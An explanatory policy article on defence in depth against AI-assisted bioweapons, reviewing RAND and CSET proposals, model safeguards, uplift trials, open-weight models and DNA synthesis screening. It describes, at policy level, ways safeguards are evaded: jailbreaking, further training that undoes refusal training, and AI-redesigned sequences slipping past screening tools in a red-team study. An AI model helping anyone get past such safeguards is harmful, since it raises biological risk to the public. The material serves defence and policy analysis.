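# Layered defense against AI-enabled biological threats

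## Why RAND and CSET propose several controls

Biological weapons are pathogens or toxins used deliberately to cause illness or death. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have debated whether artificial intelligence makes such weapons easier to produce, by explaining laboratory work to people with little training or by helping trained scientists design new agents. The RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit policy institute, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) both recommend defense in depth, which means using several controls in sequence so that if one fails, others may still prevent or limit harm. The main options are safeguards on AI models, checks by DNA manufacturers on customers' orders, surveillance for outbreaks, and vaccines, drugs and tests to use once an outbreak has begun.

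### From an intention to an outbreak

CSET's argument starts with who would use the AI and for what. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer on the tools available in fall 2023, Batalis distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools. A chatbot is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or proposes proteins, genes or genomes.

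Batalis thought chatbots matter more than design tools for a person without scientific training. A chatbot can gather scattered material and explain the jargon, and the user doesn't need to know the right search terms. Such a person would most likely attempt a known pathogen or toxin, since the published information is about those. A trained scientist doesn't need that help but might use a design tool to narrow down candidates before testing them in the lab. In 2023, design tools required programming skill as well as knowledge of biology, which kept most novices from using them.

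That last point is now dated. Batalis predicted that a chatbot able to choose and run a design tool on request would open these tools to beginners, though she judged the early attempts too immature. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude model had designed protein binders, which are molecules that attach to a chosen target, for 14 targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Anthropic does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model.

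Batalis's main finding, though, is that experts and novices alike could cause biological harm without an AI model, because school courses, job training and the scientific literature already teach the concepts and many of the techniques. A lack of hands-on laboratory skill may hold novices back. She adds that even a chatbot that taught nothing new could attract people who had assumed that biological weapons were beyond them.

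A year later, *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) mapped the points where a government could intervene. It follows two cases: a malicious actor who sets out to make and release an agent, and an accident during legitimate research. Both begin with planning and design, when someone has an idea, gathers information and perhaps designs or modifies an agent on a computer. A legitimate scientist will often apply for a grant as well. Nothing in this phase can infect anyone. The next phase is physical execution, when the person gets equipment, supplies and biological material and works with them. The agent is then released, either deliberately or through a breach of containment, and may or may not spread. Batalis notes that real projects loop back and repeat steps, but the simplified order is good enough for deciding where to place controls.

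Safeguards on AI models act during planning and design. Synthesis screening, in which makers of DNA or RNA check each order and customer before shipping, acts when someone acquires materials. Biosurveillance (collecting and analyzing health and environmental data to detect outbreaks early) and medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) act after a biological agent is released.

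Batalis does not want to rely on AI regulation because she expects it to prevent only certain types of biological risk. A chatbot's refusals do not affect someone who plans from textbooks. Academic groups have released many biological design tools as open source, and a developer cannot monitor or restrict a tool once other people have copies. But anyone who wants a physical agent has to get materials, and health authorities have to notice an outbreak whatever its origin, so controls at those later steps work even against threats that involve no AI. Batalis also warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on synthesis screening.

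Some controls apply only to certain people. Much American oversight of research works through conditions on federal grants, and Batalis notes in her earlier explainer that a lone attacker is unlikely to seek federal funding.

### RAND's proposals, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, researchers had done a good deal of work on testing whether AI models could assist an attacker, but less on deciding how to respond. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) collected earlier proposals, most of which covered one or a few controls. They arranged the proposals by the steps leading to a biological threat and ranked them by projected feasibility and impact. The first version circulated as a RAND working paper in September 2025.

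They gave priority to seven strategies, containing twelve individual mitigations. Three of the seven concern safeguards on AI models:

- removing dangerous information from models, including by "unlearning", which means training a model to lose knowledge it has already acquired (this strategy alone bundles five mitigations);
- filtering what users enter into biological design tools and what the tools return;
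- paying outsiders who find and report safety flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty.

A fourth strategy would use AI agents for biosecurity. Two more belong to the physical phase: enforcing existing protections for materials and equipment, and examining metadata and audit logs (records of digital activity) before anyone synthesizes DNA. The last is better biosurveillance together with bioattribution, the tracing of a biological agent to its source. The researchers projected feasibility and impact rather than measuring them, so the ranking is a considered opinion about where to begin.

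RAND then held a workshop with an organization called Helena. Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues published the proceedings in May 2026 as *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*. Steph Guerra, one of their co-authors, was lead author of the fuller plan, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which RAND released in August 2026.

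The August plan has nine measures in four classes, which Axios describes as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attempts. To manage access to information, Guerra's team wants to protect some of the biological tools and datasets that drug research depends on. Companies already keep much of theirs private. Guerra worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities, and suggests tiers of access under which legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive datasets. Restrictions could slow biology, which has advanced partly because its data are open.

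For detection, the team proposes that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that the combined records may show a pattern even when each organization sees only noise in its own.

The August plan stands out for its attention to the attacker. Guerra's team describes six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a near-peer state, whose AI and life-science research comes close to that of the United States. The team distinguishes disruption, which blocks an attempt, from deterrence, which persuades an actor not to make one. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training. It will mostly fail against a state program, but a state is easier to deter, presumably because a government has more to lose if investigators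 trace an attack back to it. Groups with an ideological motive tend to be fairly vulnerable to disruption but hard to deter.

RAND's controls are partly aimed at different people, whereas in the usual layered defense each control backs up the one before. The nine measures therefore do not provide nine layers against any particular attacker. Most of the measures that restrict access are ineffective against a capable state, so the defense against one rests largely on deterrence.

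In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Guerra (2026) calls synthesis screening necessary but insufficient, and also wants limits on access to sensitive viral data. Both controls together would still miss some people, since some attackers do not depend on commercial DNA suppliers and some experts do not need AI. To deter them, she proposes combining early warning with forensic work that can identify the source of an engineered virus, so that attackers expect investigators to find them. She also argues that attackers may give up if a rapid response would keep the damage small, which is known as deterrence by denial. Because this works only if attackers have seen the response succeed, she wants governments to contain natural outbreaks quickly and publicly.

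Guerra's article gives a more optimistic view of deterring terrorists than the August plan does. She writes that the prospect of identification changes a would-be bioterrorist's calculations, but her team's profiles classify ideological groups as hard to deter. Attribution probably matters most for states, while denial has a better chance of influencing other attackers, provided they care how large the effects are.

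The August plan deliberately covers only events about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse. It focuses more on preventing a release than on coping with one, and includes preparedness mainly as a deterrent. Guerra notes that almost all modern bioterrorism has instead involved substances such as anthrax or ricin, which harmed dozens of people at a time and did not spread between them. A measure that looks unimportant for RAND's purpose might still be worth having against these smaller attacks.

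Guerra's team also writes that the hardest of these measures would take more than four years to build, and that several would work less well if the United States adopted them alone. In the *Bulletin*, Guerra singles out China as a country whose cooperation matters.

### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic makes the attraction of layering easier to see, and also where it can go wrong. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Suppose that

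**Remaining harm = m × s × (1 − d × c)**

where *m* is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards on AI models, *s* the chance that it then gets past synthesis screening, *d* the chance that health authorities detect the outbreak in time, and *c* the share of the harm that medical countermeasures then avert. The result is a fraction of the harm that would occur with no controls at all.

If m = 0.5, s = 0.2, d = 0.8 and c = 0.75, one attempt in ten passes both preventive controls (0.5 × 0.2). Detection and countermeasures together avert 60% of the harm from those attempts (0.8 × 0.75), so 4% of the original harm remains (0.1 × 0.4). Model safeguards alone would leave 50% of the harm, screening alone 20%, and detection and countermeasures without the preventive controls 40%.

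An attacker must get past every preventive control, so adding one helps whenever it stops someone the others missed. But the response works only if detection (*d*) and countermeasures both work. In this formula, if either is zero, the response does not reduce harm, however good the other is. Raising *d* from 0.8 to 1 without improving countermeasures would cut the remaining harm from 4% to 2.5%.

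The same formula can express CSET's point about threats without AI. For an attacker who does not use an AI model, *m* = 1, and 8% of the harm remains with the other values unchanged. Without the later controls, all of it would remain. For a state program that needs neither an AI company nor a DNA supplier, *m* and *s* are both 1, and 40% remains. The formula does not include deterrence because it starts from an attempt, and deterrence would change the number of attempts.

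The multiplication is valid only if *s* is the chance that someone who has already passed the model safeguards also passes screening. These people are not a random sample. If they are more capable than the people the 0.2 estimate is based on, *s* might be 0.6, and 12% of the harm would remain, three times as much as before, even though neither control has changed.

Common-cause failure, in which two or more controls fail for the same reason, has a similar effect. Batalis's toolkit contains a likely example, although she does not use the term. AI companies deciding what to block and DNA suppliers deciding what to flag both need an agreed account of which biological outcomes are concerning, and none exists. If they use the same incomplete list, both will miss whatever it omits. Progress in biological design tools could also weaken model safeguards and screening at the same time. Testing each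 control separately and multiplying the results will therefore tend to overestimate the protection they provide together.

### What forecasters expect

Nobody has data on how often layered controls prevent AI-assisted epidemics, so the available estimates are judgments. The largest set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity researchers at think tanks and attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

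The institute asked experts how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how their answers would change under various assumptions. The median answers were as follows.

| Assumption | Risk for the year 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
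| The same as the previous row, with controls added | 0.4% |

Under the added controls, AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), and major economies would legally require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that together these controls would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI, or 0.85 of 0.95 percentage points. The superforecasters gave similar answers on how AI capabilities would raise the risk.

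These figures support layering only weakly. The respondents assumed that companies and governments had already put the controls in place, and doing that is a large part of the difficulty. They also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

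The forecasts behind the medians also varied widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a follow-up by the institute with 77 forecasters and a slightly wider definition of the outbreak. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The median fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned of a trial in which novices with AI did no better at laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. The follow-up also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, so its estimates are not for attacks alone. The threshold of 100,000 deaths is also far below RAND's, given that COVID-19 killed millions. The survey therefore does not estimate the probability of the event that RAND's nine measures are meant to prevent.

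### Possible and plausible threats

Some specialists doubt that such events should guide policy at all. In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), April Arnold and Al Mauroni complain that imagined AI bioweapons take up attention while Russia uses the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare. Arnold has worked on arms control and nonproliferation for 15 years, and Mauroni on military chemical and biological defense for 40. They trace this pattern to the years after the September 11, 2001, attacks, when people from outside the field produced alarming scenarios whose assumptions nobody tested, and those scenarios crowded out the specialists.

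Arnold and Mauroni grant that the worries about AI may be valid, but they argue that a hypothetical threat should not displace existing ones until there is a threat assessment or some basis for decisions beyond a proof of concept. This is partly because the US Defense Department's budget for chemical and biological defense has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, and each new threat spreads it more thinly. They also list offices for unconventional weapons that the federal government has cut back or closed. This gives a layered defense another common cause of failure, since several controls may depend on the same few specialists.

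The record so far partly supports their objection. Guerra herself writes that AI models cannot yet design viruses that infect humans. The AI-designed viruses that prompted her article infect bacteria, and elite scientists in well-equipped laboratories made them. She answers that there is still time to build defenses. If the hardest measures do take more than four years, a government that waits for a demonstrated weapon will start too late. That is a fair reason to begin those measures now, but it does not determine how many resources to divert from defenses against weapons that already exist.

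Another reply is that most of the controls would be useful even if no AI-assisted attack ever happened. Batalis designed her toolkit to cover harm from many sources. A surveillance system that detects an engineered virus would also detect a natural one, and better countermeasures would help against both. Training in laboratory safety makes accidents less likely.

Arnold and Mauroni would probably not be satisfied. They complain that the term "biothreat" is so loose that officials can already spend defense money on countermeasures for natural outbreaks, at the expense of preparing for deliberate ones. For a defense budget, the advantage Batalis describes is close to the problem they identify. The reply is a much better argument for public health spending, where it seems right. It also applies unevenly to the controls. Surveillance and countermeasures would be worth paying for even without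 AI, and oversight of dangerous materials probably would be too. But a chatbot's refusal to answer a question does nothing about a virus that passes from animals to people, so the case for safeguards on AI models has to rest on how much misuse they prevent.

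## Safeguards on AI models

### From training data to vetted users

Developers can first act to prevent misuse before a model exists, by filtering out training documents or genetic sequences that would teach it something hazardous. The developers of Evo 2, a biological design tool trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. But much of the knowledge that filtering removes is also useful for vaccine research, and filtering does not stop anyone who can train the model further from adding hazardous data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that other researchers trained Evo 2 further and gave it a modest ability of the kind its developers had tried to withhold.

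The next safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show a chatbot examples of requests it should decline, then reward it for declining similar ones and for answering harmless questions. These two aims conflict. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for Beam, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the numerical weights that make it work. The reward stage raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but lowered answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage recovered most of the lost helpfulness but reversed about half of the gain in refusals. The figures cover all kinds of harm, not only biology.

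Refusal training changes what a model will say but does not remove its knowledge, so companies add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers. Classifiers miss some dangerous exchanges and block some legitimate research. Companies also monitor accounts over weeks or months, since a series of requests can look worrying when no single one does. In 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution. A later Anthropic risk report lists real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls and a bug bounty among the company's measures.

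Finally, a company can keep tight limits on public use of a model and give fuller access to scientists whose identity and institution it has verified. This makes all the other safeguards less of a hindrance to legitimate research. But people can steal credentials, and some legitimate users have none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, still classifies identity checks for particular capabilities as experimental.

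Most of these safeguards apply to chatbots. According to the Forum's taxonomy, developers of biological design tools increasingly filter their data and often restrict access, but refusal training, classifiers and monitoring exist for such tools only in theory. Part of the difficulty is defining a dangerous output when the tool returns a biological sequence instead of text.

### What the safeguards have to prevent

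Safeguards on a chatbot are useful only if the chatbot would otherwise provide uplift, meaning that a person does better with the chatbot than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early test by RAND, which assigned 12 teams of three to play non-state attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

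Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean so that good logistics could not make up for hopeless biology. Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the satisfactory range.

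The study is now mostly of historical interest. It tested chatbots from summer 2023, and with only 12 teams it could have missed a small or moderate effect. One of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards. An extra team of chatbot specialists earned the highest score, but Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's biological score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers.

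Later planning trials have also found little uplift in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study of 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 139 participants in the biological part had some college biology but no degree in it. One group planned with the internet only, another used an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing how each was produced. The model produced no material uplift for biological weapons, though it did for radiological ones.

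A gain counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial, in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Ten used Beam and averaged 0.4 points, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and averaged 6.6. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because nobody worked with the internet alone, so it provides almost no evidence of how either model compares with ordinary resources.

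The results are quite different for computer-based tasks with checkable answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. Assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The chatbots made no clear difference on one long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. This suggests that some of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source.

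Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They take this as evidence that safeguards barely hinder misuse. This evidence is weaker than it seems because some of the tests leave out explicitly hazardous material, so a model with working safeguards might reasonably have answered those questions.

The largest trial in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. It led forecasters to lower their estimates slightly in the follow-up survey described earlier. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and chatbots during 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks ranged from measuring liquids accurately to growing cells and producing a harmless virus. The chatbots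 ran without safety classifiers.

Only 4 of 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of 76 without them (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% with chatbots and 12% without. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core sequence. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

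### Why the measurements disagree

Benchmarks test how well a model answers questions that an expert has already framed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, while experts score about 22%. But a novice may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, chatbots working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

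Planning trials test whether a person can turn answers into a plan that experts find credible, but nobody carries out the plan. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, visual judgment and the ability to recover from mistakes. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense if much of the difficulty comes from not having seen someone do the work.

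The trials of computer and laboratory tasks both used models from around mid-2025, which are now about 18 months old. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis, according to which such trials understate the risk because hands-on experience is less necessary than researchers assume. For now, uplift on knowledge tasks is well established, and uplift in the laboratory is probably modest for novices. There is much less evidence about people with some training, who may benefit more because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

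### Viruses designed with AI

In August 2026, *Science* published work by Stanford researchers who had used two design tools, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers started from a small natural phage and tested their designs in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the phages were viable and that their sequences differed substantially from known ones. They also cite work by Black and colleagues suggesting that Evo 2's viable designs stay fairly close to known phages.

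The phage work is good evidence that a model can propose a whole genome that works, a larger achievement than proposing a single protein. But people had to turn the sequences into physical viruses and test them to find out which designs worked, and Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* describes the manual work as a barrier to any weapon. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which anyone used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed in a laboratory that it worked. However, the phage work appeared as a preprint almost a year before the journal published it, so it may understate what the tools can do now.

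### Models and tools beyond a company's control

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the company's classifiers or account monitoring. The remaining safeguards are data filtering and refusal training, and further training can undo both. For an attacker who can do that training, *m* in the earlier formula is close to 1.

Many open-weight models have little refusal training to undo. Reflection AI compared 13 of them using the test from *BioTIER* (2026), which has 398 high-risk biological requests and 144 harmless ones. The most cautious model refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam refused 64.6% and a third model 61.3%. The other ten each refused at most 35.9%. All 13 models, including the most cautious, answered at least 97% of the harmless requests. The filters on Beam's training data mainly targeted personal information and sexual content, and Reflection AI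 describes filters for particular harms as future work.

Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means no material increase over comparable open-weight models. If several developers apply this test in turn, the risk could rise substantially without any single release failing, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Design tools are even more open. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled an index of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of 57 leading tools assessed in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Among those classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. A tool's potential for misuse did not correlate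 with how easily people could get it, so developers do not appear to be holding back the riskier ones. These findings also qualify the Frontier Model Forum's statement that access controls are widely used for such tools.

The companies with the strongest safeguards have little obligation to keep them. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes their measures as voluntary. All members of the Frontier Model Forum have published safety frameworks, but the Forum acknowledges that these do not specify which safeguards suit biological risks. Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no company's model report met a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

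### Anthropic's five cases

The best public evidence about account monitoring comes from Anthropic's September report (2026) on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the case studies concern biology. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes the users as researchers doing advanced work that could also serve a weapons program. Anthropic banned their accounts. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research.

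The cases show that monitoring can find people whom the earlier safeguards let through. The users in these cases also differ from the participants in the uplift trials, who were mostly novices. Vetting might not have excluded these users, because scientific credentials are evidence of competence but provide little evidence of intent.

The cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon. Research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon, so some of the banned users may have been doing legitimate work. Anthropic told reporters that it had erred on the side of caution, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The cases also cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found, as WDBO reports, and it cannot count the users it missed. Anthropic (2026) reports banning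 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, but that total covers every kind of violation. A banned user could also switch to another company's model or a downloaded one. The RAND proposal to pool warning signs would help with users who switch companies, but not with those who download a model.

### Whether to regulate models

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks AI is the wrong place to intervene. In *AI Biorisk*, an essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional written the week after RAND's red-team study appeared, he cites that study to question whether chatbots give attackers much beyond what the internet already offers. His main argument, however, is about enforcement. He argues that software spreads like other knowledge, and that improvements soon let smaller developers match what only the leading companies could do before. An attacker will not comply with a safety standard,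 so a government that wanted to keep capable models from attackers would have to remove open models and scientific datasets from the internet. Ball thinks this would require something like China's internet censorship.

He would regulate physical steps instead, because they depend on specialized equipment and suppliers. His proposals include mandatory synthesis screening, export controls on synthesis machines, and identity checks for customers of data centers and of laboratories that run experiments remotely. He does not object to standards for AI in particular uses, such as medical devices.

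CSIS takes the opposing view that model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis are "two critical choke points". It warns that screening against fixed lists may miss new AI-generated sequences. But for models, it mainly recommends federal funding and government testing, including tests of design tools. Neither requires the censorship that Ball fears, so the two positions are closer in practice than they appear.

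Ball's point about enforcement is now much stronger than his evidence about chatbots, which the results on computer tasks have undermined. The best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison scored 56.4% on a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test, about the same as the 52% reported for leading models on a different version. Someone whom one company refuses can therefore get comparable answers to such questions from an open-weight model like this, if they can run or rent one. Safeguards on the leading companies' models are still worth having where those models are well ahead, and against people who would not look for an alternative, but they are a weak reason to relax controls on physical materials.

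## Screening DNA orders

### From a file to a molecule

To use a genetic sequence stored on a computer, someone has to make the corresponding DNA or RNA, and laboratories often order it from commercial suppliers. Biosecurity specialists therefore call synthesis a chokepoint. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues this at length. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on screening.

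They and their research partners assessed more than 200 other points where a government might intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as screening DNA orders. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for DNA reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Price is no longer much of an obstacle. IFP estimates that genetic material that cost $300,000 in 2002 would now cost less than $1,000.

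Some ways of obtaining a dangerous pathogen bypass the screening of DNA orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on reporting by *Science*. IFP considers collections of live pathogens about as important to secure as DNA synthesis. New laboratory techniques have made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own, according to Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, November 2026).

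### What happens to an order

When an order arrives, software compares it with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two comparisons, one of the DNA itself and one of the protein it would produce, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the resemblance passes a set threshold, the software flags the order.

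The supplier also checks whether the customer's institution is legitimate, whether the buyer is who they claim to be, and whether the stated purpose makes sense. Suppliers differ on when they do these checks. The 2024 American framework required them for orders containing a sequence of concern and for purchases of synthesis machines, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

A specialist then reviews the flagged orders. Many are false alarms, because dangerous organisms also have many harmless genes. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to pathogens or toxins. The reviewer may ask the customer for an explanation. The supplier then ships or refuses the order, and may report the customer to the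 authorities.

Current screening checks whether an order resembles known sequences of concern. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as a limited test that can rule out those sequences and their close variants. It may miss a hazardous sequence that resembles nothing in the database. AI models trained on biological data could instead predict what a sequence would do. Such a prediction could catch an unfamiliar hazard and recognize when a gene from a dangerous organism is harmless. But it can also miss hazards or flag harmless sequences, and checking its accuracy on truly hazardous proteins would mean making some of them. For now, prediction seems better suited to supplementing matching than replacing it.

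### The Microsoft-led test

The best-known test of matching appears in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025. The Microsoft-led team used openly available AI design software to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding sequences through the screening tools that DNA suppliers use to see how many the tools would flag.

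The tools did not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, and thousands got through. One tool missed more than three quarters of the sequences. The researchers kept the weakness secret while tool developers prepared a fix. Wittmann and colleagues reported in a preprint of the study that, after the fix, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work.

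The study was done entirely on computers, without making the redesigned proteins, so it does not show how many of the missed ones would have been dangerous. IFP notes that when researchers later made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. This suggests that the original weakness was less serious than the raw miss rate implies. However, the 97% figure is a share of sequences, not attackers, and it applies to design software from around 2023.

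In July 2026, the same team published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, which tested the four repaired tools on shorter pieces of DNA. Two tools detected the pieces robustly without further changes, exceeding the standard in the 2024 American framework. The other two improved after an upgrade. The researchers still concluded that alternatives to sequence matching are urgently needed.

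Other specialists also doubt that repairs will be enough for long. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the developers of a free screening system expect screening to keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but think protein design will gradually undermine it. Sentinel Bio's staff have become more worried this year. In June they wrote that AI-assisted evasion was not the most pressing problem, because a supplier that does not screen is a much simpler problem. By November, Monrad and colleagues thought AI agents might have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further repairs. They still support screening but say they would give it lower priority if it stopped working well. Alexanian, who now runs Sentinel Bio's DNA program, was a researcher on the Microsoft-led study.

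### How many suppliers have to screen

Screening tools help only if suppliers use them. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade, but not every supplier belongs. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the test order. IFP says that specialists hotly debated the methods of a similar 2025 study, but that several unpublished studies support its general conclusion that screening across the industry is inadequate.

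IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers must screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. The figure comes partly from a model that Sentinel Bio built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. In the model, an attacker may give up before ordering, find a supplier that does not screen, or get past the screening at one that does. An attacker who fails can try again unless the police intervene. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the modeled benefit grows rapidly only above 50 to 60%. IFP describes 80% as more of a target than a threshold, so 75% would still be worth having.

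Coverage matters because a buyer can order from a supplier that does not screen. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of suppliers screen and that their screening detects 95% of dangerous orders. Screening would stop someone who picks a supplier at random 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.95), but it would never stop someone who knows which suppliers do not screen. In the formula from the first section, *s* would be 0.24 for the first person and 1 for the second. Even software that detected every dangerous order would stop the first person only 80% of the time and the second not at all.

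The 76% chance of refusal also applies to a single order. If nothing follows a refusal, the first person can keep trying and will eventually succeed. If each refusal instead has a 50% chance of ending the attempt, because the person gives up or the police step in, the chance of eventual success is about 39%. Reporting suspicious customers is therefore nearly as important as refusing them.

Buyers who know which DNA suppliers don't screen orders can choose those suppliers, so IFP argues that attackers should not be able to tell who screens. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars carried it, because thieves could not see which cars were protected. Similarly, an attacker who doesn't know whether a supplier screens risks an investigation with every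 order.

The comparison with car theft is weaker than it looks. A car thief steals many cars, so even a small risk per theft adds up, whereas an attacker may need only one successful purchase. In IFP's own model, low coverage has almost no value, which also contradicts the comparison. Attackers' uncertainty about which suppliers screen may be hard to preserve, too. IFP warns against public lists of suppliers that screen, but a rule that sends buyers to certified suppliers requires buyers to know who is certified. Deterrence probably does help against people who fear arrest, so 80% coverage may be worth more against them than the simple multiplication suggests, but this is a poor reason for a government to settle for 80% if it could get more.

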